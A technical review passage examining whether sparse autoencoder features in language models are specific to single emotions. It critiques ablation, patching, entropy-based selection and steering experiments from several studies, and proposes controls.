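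The study measured these effects relative to how much each feature's activation normally varies. If a feature barely activates on web text, a tiny but consistent increase can count as a large effect. An emotion study should also compare the increase with the feature's activation on real examples. If inserting "tears" and "funeral" into a weather report raises a "sadness" feature to 0.5, and sad stories without those words raise it to 9, the words explain very little of the feature's activation.

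Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature strongly if the hypothesis was right. Others were paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the content but changed the wording, intended to barely activate the feature. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down".

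This is a very strict standard. SAE features make some errors even on artificial data, so a persistent search would probably find counterexamples to even a good emotion feature. Counting the failures in a fixed set of paraphrases would be more informative than showing that some exist. The procedure is still a good source of test texts. For a "sadness" feature, the model could rewrite a grieving letter without the usual vocabulary of grief, and write cheerful texts full of rain, empty chairs and old photographs.

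Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent cue words more readily than other content. Suppose each reasoning text contains one fixed cue, plus content that varies from text to text across many directions. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, their sparsity penalty reduces every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Let the cue have length 1, and let the varied content have the same total length, spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. With $\lambda/2 = 0.3$, the cue survives at 0.7, but nearly all the varied components become zero. By their formula, at most 0.3 per cent of the varied content's squared length survives.

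For sadness, the cue might be the word "tears", and the varied content would be all the other ways of conveying sadness. But the argument holds only if those other ways have no direction in common. If the language model represents them all partly along one "sadness" direction, an SAE can keep that direction as easily as it can keep a word. The results of Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that at least one model has such directions, since a vector computed from stories that never name the emotion also responded to new scenarios. The failure of the reasoning features is therefore a reason to run lexical controls on every emotion feature, but not to expect them all to fail.

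## Does removing or transplanting a feature affect one emotion or many?

Comparison texts show what makes a feature fire but not how it affects the model's output, so researchers test that by intervening on the feature. In ablation, they set its activation to zero and measure what changes. In activation patching, they copy its activation from one text into the model's run on another. If a "sadness" feature affects only sadness, removing it should make the model less likely to call the widow's sentence sad but should not change its answers about fear and anger. Copying the feature's activation from a sad text into the run on a fearful one should change the model's answer to "sadness".

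Bangzhao Shu, Arinjay Singh and Mai ElSherief ran both tests in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, the study that separated features that affect six emotions evenly from those that affect them unevenly. They used seven open models: two Gemma 2 models, four Gemma 3 models, and Llama 3.1 8B. Every layer had its own SAE, with about 16,000 features for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. The Gemma 3 models had SAEs at two levels of sparsity, giving 11 combinations of model and SAE set. The 9,870 texts came from four datasets in which people had reported their own emotions.

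The researchers placed each text in a fixed prompt that ends "the emotion implied is:". They compared the model's logits for six possible next words (anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust) and took the word with the highest logit as the model's answer.

### From a whole dictionary to about 250 features

The researchers recorded features only at the last token of the prompt, which is always a colon. They dropped features that fired there on fewer than 1 per cent of the texts (about 99 texts). Then, for each emotion, they kept the features whose average activation on texts with that label ranked in the top 10 per cent. Neither filter compares one emotion with another, so a feature that fires strongly at every colon passes both filters for all six emotions.

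Next they switched off each remaining feature and measured the change in the logits. An earlier version of the paper, which covered three of the models and used a somewhat different method, lists features from Gemma 2 2B along with the emotions they affected:

| Automatic label (shortened) | Emotions affected |
|---|---|
| emotions in various contexts | all six |
| programming and software development | all six |
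| colons | all but surprise |
| loss and sadness | sadness |
| legal and regulatory concerns | fear |
| punctuation and formatting | anger |

The colon feature is expected because the prompt ends in a colon. The last two rows show that ablating a feature can change the score of a single emotion word even when the feature has no obvious connection to that emotion, so an uneven effect is not enough to justify an emotion label.

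### Normalised entropy

To sort the features, Shu and colleagues measured how evenly each one's effects were spread. Let $w_e$ be a feature's effect on the logit for emotion $e$. Its share of the total effect is

$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|}$$

and the normalised entropy of the six shares is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_e p_e \ln p_e$$

$H$ is 0 if the whole effect falls on one emotion and 1 if it is spread equally across all six. The table gives $H$ for some invented features.

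| Feature acts on | Shares | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| sadness only | 1 | 0 |
| anger and disgust only | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.39 |
| mostly sadness | 0.75, and five of 0.05 | 0.54 |
| mostly anger and disgust | 0.45, 0.45, and four of 0.025 | 0.61 |
| four unpleasant emotions | four of 0.25 | 0.77 |
| all six emotions | six of 1/6 | 1 |

For the "mostly sadness" feature, the entropy is (0.216 + 0.749)/1.792 = 0.54. This is higher than for the feature that acts only on anger and disgust, although three-quarters of the "mostly sadness" feature's effect falls on one emotion. Low entropy means that a feature affects few emotions, but not necessarily only one. The largest single share is a better guide to whether a feature acts mainly on one emotion, and it is 0.75 for the "mostly sadness" feature and 0.5 for the anger and disgust feature.

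Shu and colleagues set the cutoff by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the spread of entropies as the sum of two bell curves. They assigned each feature to the curve that more probably produced it and called the features in the lower group emotion-selective. The cutoff therefore depends on the entropies of the other features. For example, if the two curves had the same width and weight and were centred on 0.70 and 0.95, the cutoff would be 0.825, and a feature that acts equally on all four unpleasant emotions would count as selective. The method also produces two groups when the entropies vary smoothly with no gap between them.

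The formula also takes absolute values, so it ignores whether removing a feature raises or lowers each logit. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logits for anger, disgust, fear and sadness by 1 each, and raises those for joy and surprise by 1 each. This feature separates unpleasant from pleasant emotions, but its six shares are equal, so its entropy is 1. A feature that raises all six logits equally also has an entropy of 1, yet removing it cannot change the model's answer, which depends only on the differences between the logits. The group of "shared" features could contain both kinds, so its existence doesn't show whether the model has features for affective text in general or only for valence.

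Keeping the signs and subtracting the average effect would separate the two features. The valence feature would then have effects of −2/3 on each unpleasant emotion and +4/3 on joy and surprise, while the other feature would have none. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a related test that keeps the signs when choosing features, because only features that contribute to the target class matter there.

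Finally, Shu and colleagues ranked the emotion-selective features by effect and removed the top one, then the top two together, and so on up to the top 30. They kept the smallest number at which the combined effect levelled off. This left an average of 251 features per model across the 11 combinations, or about 3.3 per layer for each emotion. The features first appeared around the early-middle layers, where their effects were weak, and had stronger effects in later layers.

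Fear had the fewest features per layer and the strongest average effect per feature, followed by surprise. Disgust was at the other extreme, with more features and weaker effects, and sadness showed the same pattern less strongly. The earlier version of the paper reported no disgust-specific features because the feature labels mentioned things like negative sentiment and emotional turmoil. The current version finds disgust features that are weak and spread out, which seems the safer conclusion given how unreliable labels are.

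### Anger with disgust, surprise with joy

The sets of features for different emotions overlapped a little. Shu and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. Anger and disgust had the highest average, 0.12, which would mean about four shared features if each set had 20. The index reached 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B, or about six shared features, but averaged 0.065 in the Gemma 3 12B models. For surprise and joy, it averaged 0.05.

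These figures are low partly because the entropy step had already removed the features that act evenly on all six emotions, which left little room for the remaining sets to overlap. But features that act on just two emotions can survive that step, so the higher figure for anger and disgust is more informative than the low figures for other pairs.

Different features can also be active on the same texts. Shu and colleagues averaged the activations of the features in each emotion's set and correlated these averages across texts. The correlation was 0.48 for disgust and anger and 0.30 for surprise and joy. Some of this correlation comes from features that the sets share. If two sets of 20 features had four in common, and all the features varied independently and by the same amount, the averages would correlate at 4/20 = 0.2. Recalculating the correlation without the shared features would show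 how much of the 0.48 comes from different features that fire together.

The correlations could explain why models confuse these emotions, as Shu and colleagues suggest, or they could reflect texts that express both. Someone who writes "The landlord let sewage drip into our kitchen for a month" is probably both disgusted and angry, so activating both sets of features would be accurate. Shu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human annotators often found the two emotions together and had trouble with surprise. For their own labels, Shu and colleagues used writers' reports, and in one of the datasets they kept only texts with a single label and used GPT-4o to remove those where the labelled emotion covered just part of the text. But a text with one label can still express more than one emotion, so a fairer test would calculate the correlation only on texts that several raters found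 disgusted but not angry, or the reverse.

The earlier version of the paper offers some evidence that the confusion goes beyond mixed texts. A simple classifier predicted the emotion from the SAE activations at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. It separated positive from negative texts by about layer 5 and began to distinguish fear and sadness from anger around layer 8. It distinguished disgust from anger only after layer 17, and still did poorly on surprise and joy at the last layer. The texts would be equally mixed at every layer, so mixing cannot explain why disgust became separable so late, though it could still limit the classifier's accuracy at the last layer.

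The order suggests that a feature from an early layer is more likely to track valence than a specific emotion.

Some features seem narrower than the emotion they affect. Shu and colleagues grouped the texts by which features they activated and read the strongest examples in each group. In some models, joy split into shared experiences and personal achievements. Disgust sometimes split into physical contamination and violations of social norms, with finer divisions in larger models. Sadness was harder to divide because most of its groups centred on loss, such as bereavement or separation. A "sadness" feature from this study could therefore be a feature for loss, which would include the widow's sentence but might miss sadness without an obvious cause. These groupings depend on how the researchers read the examples. Shu and colleagues also acknowledge that wider SAEs might divide the emotions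 further, but they did not test this.

### What happens when the features are gone

To test whether the model needs the selected features, Shu and colleagues removed all the features selected for one emotion from one layer at a time. They counted how many of the model's correct answers for that emotion changed to another emotion. In Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 20 per cent of the answers changed when the features were removed from the earliest layers, compared with up to about 80 per cent for the final layers.

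They infer that emotion information becomes more concentrated in later layers. Another explanation is that after an early ablation, later attention layers can reread the text before the final colon and restore what the researchers removed. An ablation near the last layer leaves few layers in which this could happen. Removing the set from several consecutive layers at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

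Fear had the highest peak rate across layers, followed by joy. Disgust had the lowest, and surprise the second lowest. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models generally had lower rates, particularly for sadness and fear. A low rate doesn't show that the features lack specificity. For example, if contamination and moral violation have separate features, removing one group may leave the other to produce the answer "disgust". The rate also depends on how far ahead the correct answer was. Lowering "sadness" by 2 logits doesn't change the answer if it leads by 3, but lowering "disgust" by 0.6 does if it leads by 0.5.

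To show that a set of features acts only on fear, a test must also measure how removing them affects other emotions. If removal changes 80 per cent of answers for fear texts and 70 per cent for anger texts, the set probably represents tense, unpleasant states in general. If only 5 per cent of the anger answers change, the set is much more specific to fear.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* describes targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing features affects one class or many. Researchers train a separate classifier to detect each class from the model's activations. They then remove the SAE features most relevant to one class and compare the loss of accuracy for that class with the loss for the others. Removing features specific to sadness would lower the sadness classifier's accuracy without affecting the fear classifier's.

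The summary score of this test is noisy, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports five calculations of the score for one Gemma 2 2B SAE, with only the random seed changed. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, and a difference of less than 0.083 between two single scores could be noise. With 500 features removed, the score got worse as SAEs received more training. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use it to evaluate SAEs. The audit compared whole dictionaries rather than individual emotion features, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with several seeds and report the damage to each emotion instead of one combined score.

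### Transplanting features

In the patching experiments, Shu and colleagues copied the activations of one emotion's features from a text with that emotion into a text with another. They counted how often the answer changed to the source emotion. These rates also generally rose in later layers.

How much patching shows about specificity depends on the pair of emotions. If patching sadness features into a joyful text changes the model's answer to "sadness", the features may only have made the text seem unpleasant, with "sadness" as the most likely unpleasant answer. The change from "fear" to "sadness" is harder to explain this way because both emotions are unpleasant. A change between anger and disgust, or between fear and anger, is even harder to explain by general affect because those emotions are also more similar in arousal. An average over all pairs would hide these differences.

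Shu and colleagues found that disgust features are weak and that anger features often overshadow them. If a disgust feature also raised the logit for "anger", copying it into a joyful text could change the answer to "anger". Its effect on the answer would then make it an anger feature, or a feature for both emotions, no matter how well disgusted texts activate it. Counting only the answers that change to the source emotion, here disgust, would record this case as a failure and miss the shift to a closely related emotion. A table showing how often each source emotion leads to each answer would distinguish a weak feature from one that acts on the wrong emotion.

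Zeroing a feature may also hide differences that patching would reveal. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) gives an example from a speech-generating system, though it tested parts of the network rather than SAE features. The same 13 components were among the most important for anger, happiness and sadness, and on their own they reproduced 79 to 86 per cent of the effect of the full sets. This overlap suggests a general emotion mechanism, but the components' activations differed between emotions. When the researchers replaced the activations for the intended emotion with those for another, the measure of the intended emotion fell in 47 of 48 cases.

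A component of this kind can output many different vectors, whereas an SAE feature only adds varying amounts of a single direction. A shared SAE feature could therefore differ between emotions only in its strength. To check this, researchers could replace a feature's activation on a sad text with its usual activation on frightened texts, instead of with zero. If the model's answer barely changes, the feature probably contributes about the same to both emotions.

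### Amplifying disgust and surprise

If a model has weak disgust features, making them stronger should improve its recognition of disgust. Shu and colleagues amplified features for weakly represented emotions and report that this can correct some of the model's errors. They also trained one multiplier for each selected feature to improve the answers for all six emotions together. The training penalised multipliers far from 1 and changes to the model's ordinary word predictions.

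The earlier version of the paper gives the results for three models. The table shows F1 scores before and after the change.

| Model | Disgust | Surprise | Anger | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.35 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.85 |

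Disgust improved greatly in Gemma 2 2B, and anger improved too. If the multipliers had simply made the model label angry texts as disgust, the score for anger should have fallen. Surprise improved less in two of the models, and its score stayed below 0.5 in all three. That fits the finding that the simple classifier never fully separated surprise from joy. Amplifying a feature that responds to both pleasant surprises and ordinary joy would produce more "surprise" answers, many of them wrong.

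The gain for disgust cannot be attributed to disgust features alone, because all the multipliers changed together. In Gemma 2 2B, training reduced a feature for expressions of anger to 0.81 of its normal strength, which would also favor disgust over anger. One of the largest increases, to 1.53, was in a feature whose ablation had affected disgust but whose label refers to power dynamics and social interactions. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen features left the scores unchanged, so the effect depends on which features are chosen.

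The intervention needed little training, which suggests that the model already had most of the information. With one labelled example per emotion, the average F1 score for disgust in Gemma 2 2B was 0.58, compared with 0.28 without intervention, and with 400 examples it was 0.59. Putting one example of each emotion in the prompt, without changing the activations, gave a score of 0.61. Gemma 2 2B may therefore have distinguished disgust fairly well before the intervention but rarely answered with the word "disgust". If so, some of the features may affect how often the model uses the word more than how well it recognises disgust. The score for surprise stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 regardless of the number of training examples, which looks more like missing information than a tendency to avoid the word.

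### Six possible answers

With only six labels, a feature for several emotions could look specific to one. Joy is the only clearly pleasant label, so pride, relief and affection would all have to count as joy. Removing a feature for pleasant emotion in general would therefore mainly lower "joy" and could give the feature a low entropy. Similarly, sadness is the only calm, unpleasant label, so a feature that also covers loneliness, weariness and boredom could look specific to sadness.

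The results for fear are better evidence because the list also includes anger, which has similar valence and arousal. A feature that lowers "fear" much more than "anger" must encode more than an unpleasant, agitated state. Fear also had the most concentrated features and the highest rate of changed answers under ablation. A feature that seems specific to fear might still encode danger, which is common in frightening texts but can also occur in calm safety instructions.

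Adding answers such as "boredom", "loneliness", "relief" and "pride" would test these alternatives without new texts or a new SAE, because the researchers would only have to record more logits during the same ablations. If removing a "sadness" feature lowered "boredom" as much as "sadness", the feature would represent a family of calm, unpleasant states. Shu and colleagues chose the six labels because earlier emotion research uses them widely, and limited the model to those words so that its answers would be easy to score. That choice makes sense for a study of recognition errors, but it leaves largely open how specific the joy and sadness features are.

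### Emotion features or answer features

At the final colon, the model has processed the text and is about to produce an emotion word. A feature active there may represent fear in the story, or it may only help produce the word "fear". Removing either kind of feature would lower the logit for "fear", and transplanting either kind could change another answer to "fear".

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using public SAEs of the same width as those Shu and colleagues used. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much the probability of a promoted token rises when they amplify the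 feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. For example, one feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 promotes forms of the word "hair". It has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, meaning that none of the tokens that activate it most are among those it promotes. In Shu and colleagues' test, a feature that promotes "fear" in the same way would be hard to distinguish from an emotion feature. The strongest effects in that test also came from late layers.

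The earlier version of their paper follows one example through Gemma 2 2B. In the example, the writer's aeroplane hits turbulence and suddenly drops. Influential features at the final token have labels about film stunts in layer 16, evacuations in layer 17 and the psychological effects of fear in layer 18. In the last layer, the most influential feature concerns intense fear and horror. The stunt and evacuation features suggest that the model used the content of the story. But the first fear feature appears in layer 18 of 26, roughly where Arad and colleagues found that features start to match what the model is about to write. The example therefore doesn't show whether the fear features represent the writer's state or the model's upcoming answer.

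Shu and colleagues defend their use of the final token because it combines information from the whole text and directly determines the answer. They also cite earlier work in which emotion information and its influence on the answer increased towards the end of the prompt. These are good reasons to look there for features that affect the answer, but they would also apply to a feature that prepares an answer word.

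One of the four datasets masks the word for the labelled emotion, so the model cannot copy its answer from those texts. But it still has to produce a word such as "sadness" after reading them, so features that only prepare the answer word could be active on these texts too.

Selecting features at the final token may also miss features that respond to emotion while the model is reading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a score based on the final token with the estimated effect of removing each feature at every position. Across GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, it found 217 cases in which the final-token score implied little or no effect but the estimated effect was not negligible. In 213 of these, the feature never fired at the final token. A feature can fire on "died" in the widow's sentence and still affect the answer, because attention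 carries its information to the colon. Shu and colleagues' first filter would discard that feature, however specific it was to sadness.

Changing the form of the answer would help distinguish features that represent fear in the text from those that only promote the word "fear". The prompt could list the emotions as options A to F, shuffled for each text, and ask for a letter. Removing a feature that only promotes the word "fear" should then have little effect on the choice, but removing one that represents fear in the text should still lower the probability of the letter for fear. Researchers could also remove the feature only from the tokens of the story, before the question appears. If that changes answers of "fear" but not answers of "anger", the feature does more than promote the word "fear".

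## Does steering with a feature produce one emotion?

Ablation and patching can change which emotion a model names after reading a text, while steering changes the text the model writes. If a feature affects only sadness, adding its direction to the activations while the model describes a train journey should make the description express sadness, but not fear, boredom or general gloom.

### Adding a direction to the residual stream

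To steer a model, researchers choose a strength $\alpha$ and add the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Dividing $d$ by its own length makes the push always have length $\alpha$. Some studies leave the division out. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds $\alpha d$ with $\alpha$ fixed at 5, so the size of the push depends on the length of the SAE's directions. In the public SAEs for Gemma 2, every direction has length 1. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026) measured 40 directions in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. Without the division, the same $\alpha$ would push that model up to about two and a half times as far with one feature as with another.

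Even with the division, strengths are not comparable between models. Presa and Oliveira needed strengths of 8 to 14 for most emotions in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. The length of the residual stream is a likelier cause than the lengths of the directions, to which they attribute most of the gap, because their formula already divides by the direction's length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average residual stream length of 35 at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 772 at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model in the same family as Gemma 2 9B. A push of length 10 is 29 per cent of the average length in the Llama layer and 1.3 per cent in the Gemma layer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, avoid the problem by setting each push to a chosen fraction of the residual stream's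 length.

The strength needed also varies between features and layers. In a 9-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7 per cent of the tested features at layer 20 did not respond at any strength tried, compared with 46 per cent at layer 36. A "sadness" feature that has no effect at one strength may therefore still have one at a higher strength.

### The logit lens

The logit lens estimates what a direction promotes without generating any text. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one logit per token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a feature's direction:

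$$\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(d)$$

LN is the model's final normalisation step, which some versions of the method leave out. The tokens with the highest values in $\ell$ are the ones the direction promotes most, as in the lists on Neuronpedia.

The logit lens skips all the layers between the feature and the output, so it can miss indirect effects. The Llama feature that Presa and Oliveira chose for sadness promotes an almost meaningless list of tokens, yet all five texts they generated with it were sad. Their horror feature promotes word endings such as "-lessly" and "-fulness". The logit lens also works poorly for words that the model splits into several tokens. Gemma splits the French "tristesse" into "trist" and "esse", and the researchers found only about six usable French words per emotion, compared with about 18 in English.

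### A search for 27 emotions

Presa and Oliveira searched for features that make a model write about each of Cowen and Keltner's 27 emotions. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with a public SAE of 131,072 features at a layer about halfway through the network. To find features that fired more on scenes for one emotion than on scenes for the others, they wrote 135 short scenes by hand, five per emotion.

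The search had three stages:

1. The logit lens ranked features by how strongly they promoted words for the target emotion.
2. A language model rated each leading candidate's 25 most promoted tokens from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the emotion.
3. The researchers steered with the best candidates while the model wrote a scene. Five language models then each chose one emotion from a list, and the scene counted as a success if at least three chose the target.

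The researchers divided the 27 emotions into groups of 12 and 15, each with its own list of answers. Both models reached all 12 emotions in the smaller group. In the larger group, Llama reached all 15 and Gemma reached 11, which brought Llama's total to 27 and Gemma's to 23.

Many of these successes rest on two or three texts. A feature that produced its target emotion only 60 per cent of the time would still succeed on both of two texts 36 per cent of the time. The researchers' standard for calling a feature specific is stricter. At least four of seven texts must express the target emotion, and no other emotion may appear in more than one.

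Some of the successful features also have little obvious connection to their emotion. The feature that steered Llama towards disgust mainly strengthens statements such as "As a language model, I do not…". The corresponding feature in Gemma counted as a success for fear. When steered towards envy, Gemma repeated words for envy without forming a coherent scene, but the judges still chose "envy". The total of 27 therefore means that the researchers found some way to steer Llama towards each emotion, not that Llama has a specific feature for each one.

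### Strict, soft and forced judgements

For the group of 15, Presa and Oliveira also asked yes-or-no questions. In the strict version, they asked whether a scene "primarily" expressed the emotion. In the soft version, they asked whether the scene could plausibly evoke it. The table gives the number of emotions that passed each test.

| Judges' task | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| strict yes or no | 14 | 3 |
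| forced choice among 15 emotions | 15 | 11 |
| soft yes or no | 13 | 11 |

The researchers describe the forced choice as the more demanding test because the judge has to choose the target over 14 alternatives. But Gemma did much better on it than on the strict question. The researchers had tried more strengths and more kinds of feature by then, which explains part of the improvement. The lack of an "other" option probably explains some of it too. A judge who doesn't think a scene is mainly about envy may still choose "envy" if the other 14 emotions fit even worse.

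The list of 15 also omits sadness, horror and excitement, so a feature that produced grief could be mistaken for one that produces empathic pain. The list of 12 is better for testing sadness because it includes boredom.

Presa and Oliveira calculate that five judges guessing at random would agree on the target for only about one scene in 370. That rules out random guessing but doesn't show that each feature is specific to one emotion. Five models would probably all label a gloomy scene sad, even if the feature made every scene gloomy.

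The gap between Llama and Gemma on the strict question may reflect how the two models write. Llama's scenes used words for the emotions 1.89 times as often per token as Gemma's. The researchers suggest that Gemma conveyed emotion more through setting and imagery. The judges also agreed less about Gemma's scenes under the strict question (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than under the soft one (0.53).

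### Boredom, sadness and incoherent text

Several candidate features produced a neighbouring emotion instead of their target. An early "boredom" feature in Llama promoted "tired", "bleak" and "depressing", and the judges called five of its seven scenes sad. In Gemma, one candidate for sadness had the top rating for its promoted tokens, but it produced boredom at strengths of 400 and 800 and sadness only at 1,200. Its replacement produced sadness in both texts at each of four strengths from 200 to 1,200. This is some of the study's better evidence for a feature specific to one emotion, although it comes from only eight texts.

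As controls, the researchers also steered Llama with two random features. The judges answered "confusion" for six of the seven texts from one of them, because the texts were incoherent and "confusion" was the closest available answer.

This result makes some of the study's other findings harder to interpret. A Llama feature for aesthetic appreciation succeeded on all three texts at a strength of 8, but at 14 the judges called all three confused. A Gemma candidate for aesthetic appreciation also produced "confusion". Presa and Oliveira suggest that aesthetic appreciation and confusion are neighbours in both models, but steering hard enough to make the text incoherent would give the same result. The successful confusion feature in Llama also needed a strength of 14. It may well be genuine, since its promoted tokens include "misconception" and "confusion", but the judges would have needed an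 "incoherent" option to show this.

### Joy and adoration

The researchers found no individual Llama feature that produced joy under the strict question. They then combined the excitement feature, at a strength of 8, with a feature for reverent, grateful first-person writing, at a strength of 4.5. Five judges each assessed three texts, and all 15 judgements were "yes" for joy and none were "yes" for adoration.

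Steering toward adoration combined three features: romance, the reverent voice, and a feature that makes the model show emotion through physical detail instead of naming it. With all three, 12 of 15 judgements were for adoration and three were for joy. Without the physical-detail feature, 12 were still for adoration but eight were for joy, so adding it made the result more specific.

Emotions that need several features in one model may not need them in another. A single Gemma feature produced joy in 10 of 12 judgements. It was also the best candidate for adoration, with six of 12, so it may represent a broader pleasant state. Single features in Llama also produced joy when the judges had to choose from the list. The researchers tested only five combinations of features for each emotion, based on their own ideas of what joy and adoration consist of.

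Combining features also makes the steering vector longer. If the two directions for joy are perpendicular, their combined length is $\sqrt{8^2 + 4.5^2} \approx 9.2$, compared with 8 for excitement alone. For adoration, the combined length is about 12.7. A fair comparison would steer with each feature alone at the combined length. The 45-feature direction for fear in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* needs a similar control.

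Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this kind of control on three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder in Qwen3 1.7B. Subtracting all three directions made the model fill some recipes and instructions with meaningless placeholder codes, which appeared in seven of 72 texts. Random directions that changed the length and angle of the residual stream by about the same amount produced such codes in six of 2,400 texts. The effect therefore depended on which directions the researchers subtracted, not just on the size of the change.

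### Seven mistakes in finding emotion features

Presa and Oliveira list seven mistakes that they made or encountered while developing their method.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| reusing a strength without checking it | a feature for craving passed only after they raised the strength from 12 to 16 |
| assuming that features which fire on an emotion also promote words for it | the top feature for excitement scenes promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping" |
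| searching for incomplete word forms | a search for "bor" missed "bored" and "boring" |
| relying on one judge | a single model could mistake horror for dread |
| accepting "confusion" at face value | judges also gave this answer for incoherent text |
| trusting the ratings of promoted tokens | a feature for comedy scored 10 out of 10 but produced embarrassment in two of three texts |
| assuming that an emotion which transfers to another language comes with fluent text in it | a sad French text drifted into English |

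### What a feature responds to and what it produces

Steering can show that a feature makes a model produce text expressing one emotion, but not that the feature activates on text expressing that emotion. A feature that makes words like "sad" and "sorrow" more likely could make almost any story sad and still stay inactive on sad text. Another feature could activate on every sad text but have little effect on what the model writes.

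The Llama feature that best separated Presa and Oliveira's confusion scenes from their other scenes promoted the words "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Steering with it never produced confusion at any of the four strengths they tried. It seems to have detected the settings of the scenes instead of the emotion.

Nine of the Llama features for the group of 15 emotions came closest in the study to both responding to an emotion and producing it. The researchers chose them as candidates because they fired on the hand-written scenes, and when the researchers steered with them, at least eight of ten judgements were "yes" for the target emotion. But the selection used only five scenes per emotion, so how often these features fire on new texts, especially texts about similar emotions, is unknown.

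Arad and colleagues measured both what activates a feature and how that feature affects the output, though not specifically for emotions. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One Gemma feature activated strongly on the word "primary", but amplifying it hardly affected the text until the model began repeating "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Even features that scored high on both often promoted words that follow their trigger. For example, a feature for "contact" produced "lenses". A feature that activates on "sad" might therefore produce common continuations of that word instead of sad text.

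However, their input score counts matching words, so it is not a good measure of emotion. A feature that fired on "died" and "funeral" and promoted "grief" would have a low input score even if it represented sadness well. For an emotion feature, the two measures should be how often it fires on comparison texts and which emotions the steered texts express.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether feature descriptions matched both the text that activates a feature and the text that steering with it produces. The input test used newly written sentences, much as SAGE does. In the output test, a judge read a description and three sets of texts, one generated while steering with the feature and two while steering with random features, then chose the set that best fitted the description. Chance is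 33 per cent. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with descriptions based on the texts that activated a feature, and 57 per cent with descriptions based on the logit lens. Activation-based descriptions generally did better on the input test.

They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the logit lens description was broader than the one based on activating texts, and for another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. One of their example features fires on competitive business texts and promotes words about war, as in "trade war". An emotion feature could fire only on texts about bereavement but promote words for sadness in general.

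Choosing features by their activations alone also tends to give worse steering results, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion directions, which are not SAE features, and found that the best layer for detecting an emotion was not the best layer for producing it.

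### Controls for a steering test

A test of whether a feature produces only sadness must let judges answer that a text shows another emotion, several emotions or no clear emotion, or that it is incoherent. The table uses invented results to show the percentage of texts that received each answer for two features and a random one.

| Feature | "Sadness" in a forced choice | Sadness only | Several unpleasant emotions | Other or no clear emotion | Incoherent |
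|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88 | 76 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Q | 84 | 12 | 74 | 8 | 6 |
| random | 12 | 4 | 6 | 78 | 12 |

Features P and Q look almost the same in the forced choice. With more answer options, P looks fairly specific to sadness, while Q looks like a feature for unpleasant emotions in general. Researchers could also have each text rated separately for every emotion, which would show how sadness and boredom change together.

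Steering with random features shows what steering does regardless of emotion, but it is too easy a comparison on its own. Researchers should also steer with features for similar emotions, such as boredom and loneliness, and check whether each one produces mainly its own emotion. Another comparison could use the method of Sun, Li and colleagues, who steered Qwen3 8B with groups of SAE features for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). If lowering valence and arousal produced the same texts as steering with a "sadness" feature, there would be little reason to call that feature specific to sadness.

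These comparisons need matched steering strengths. Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched the average change in the model's next-token probabilities, because a push of the same size can have very different effects with different features. Random directions can also degrade the model's text, and in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's matched control they reduced its variety of words by about a third.

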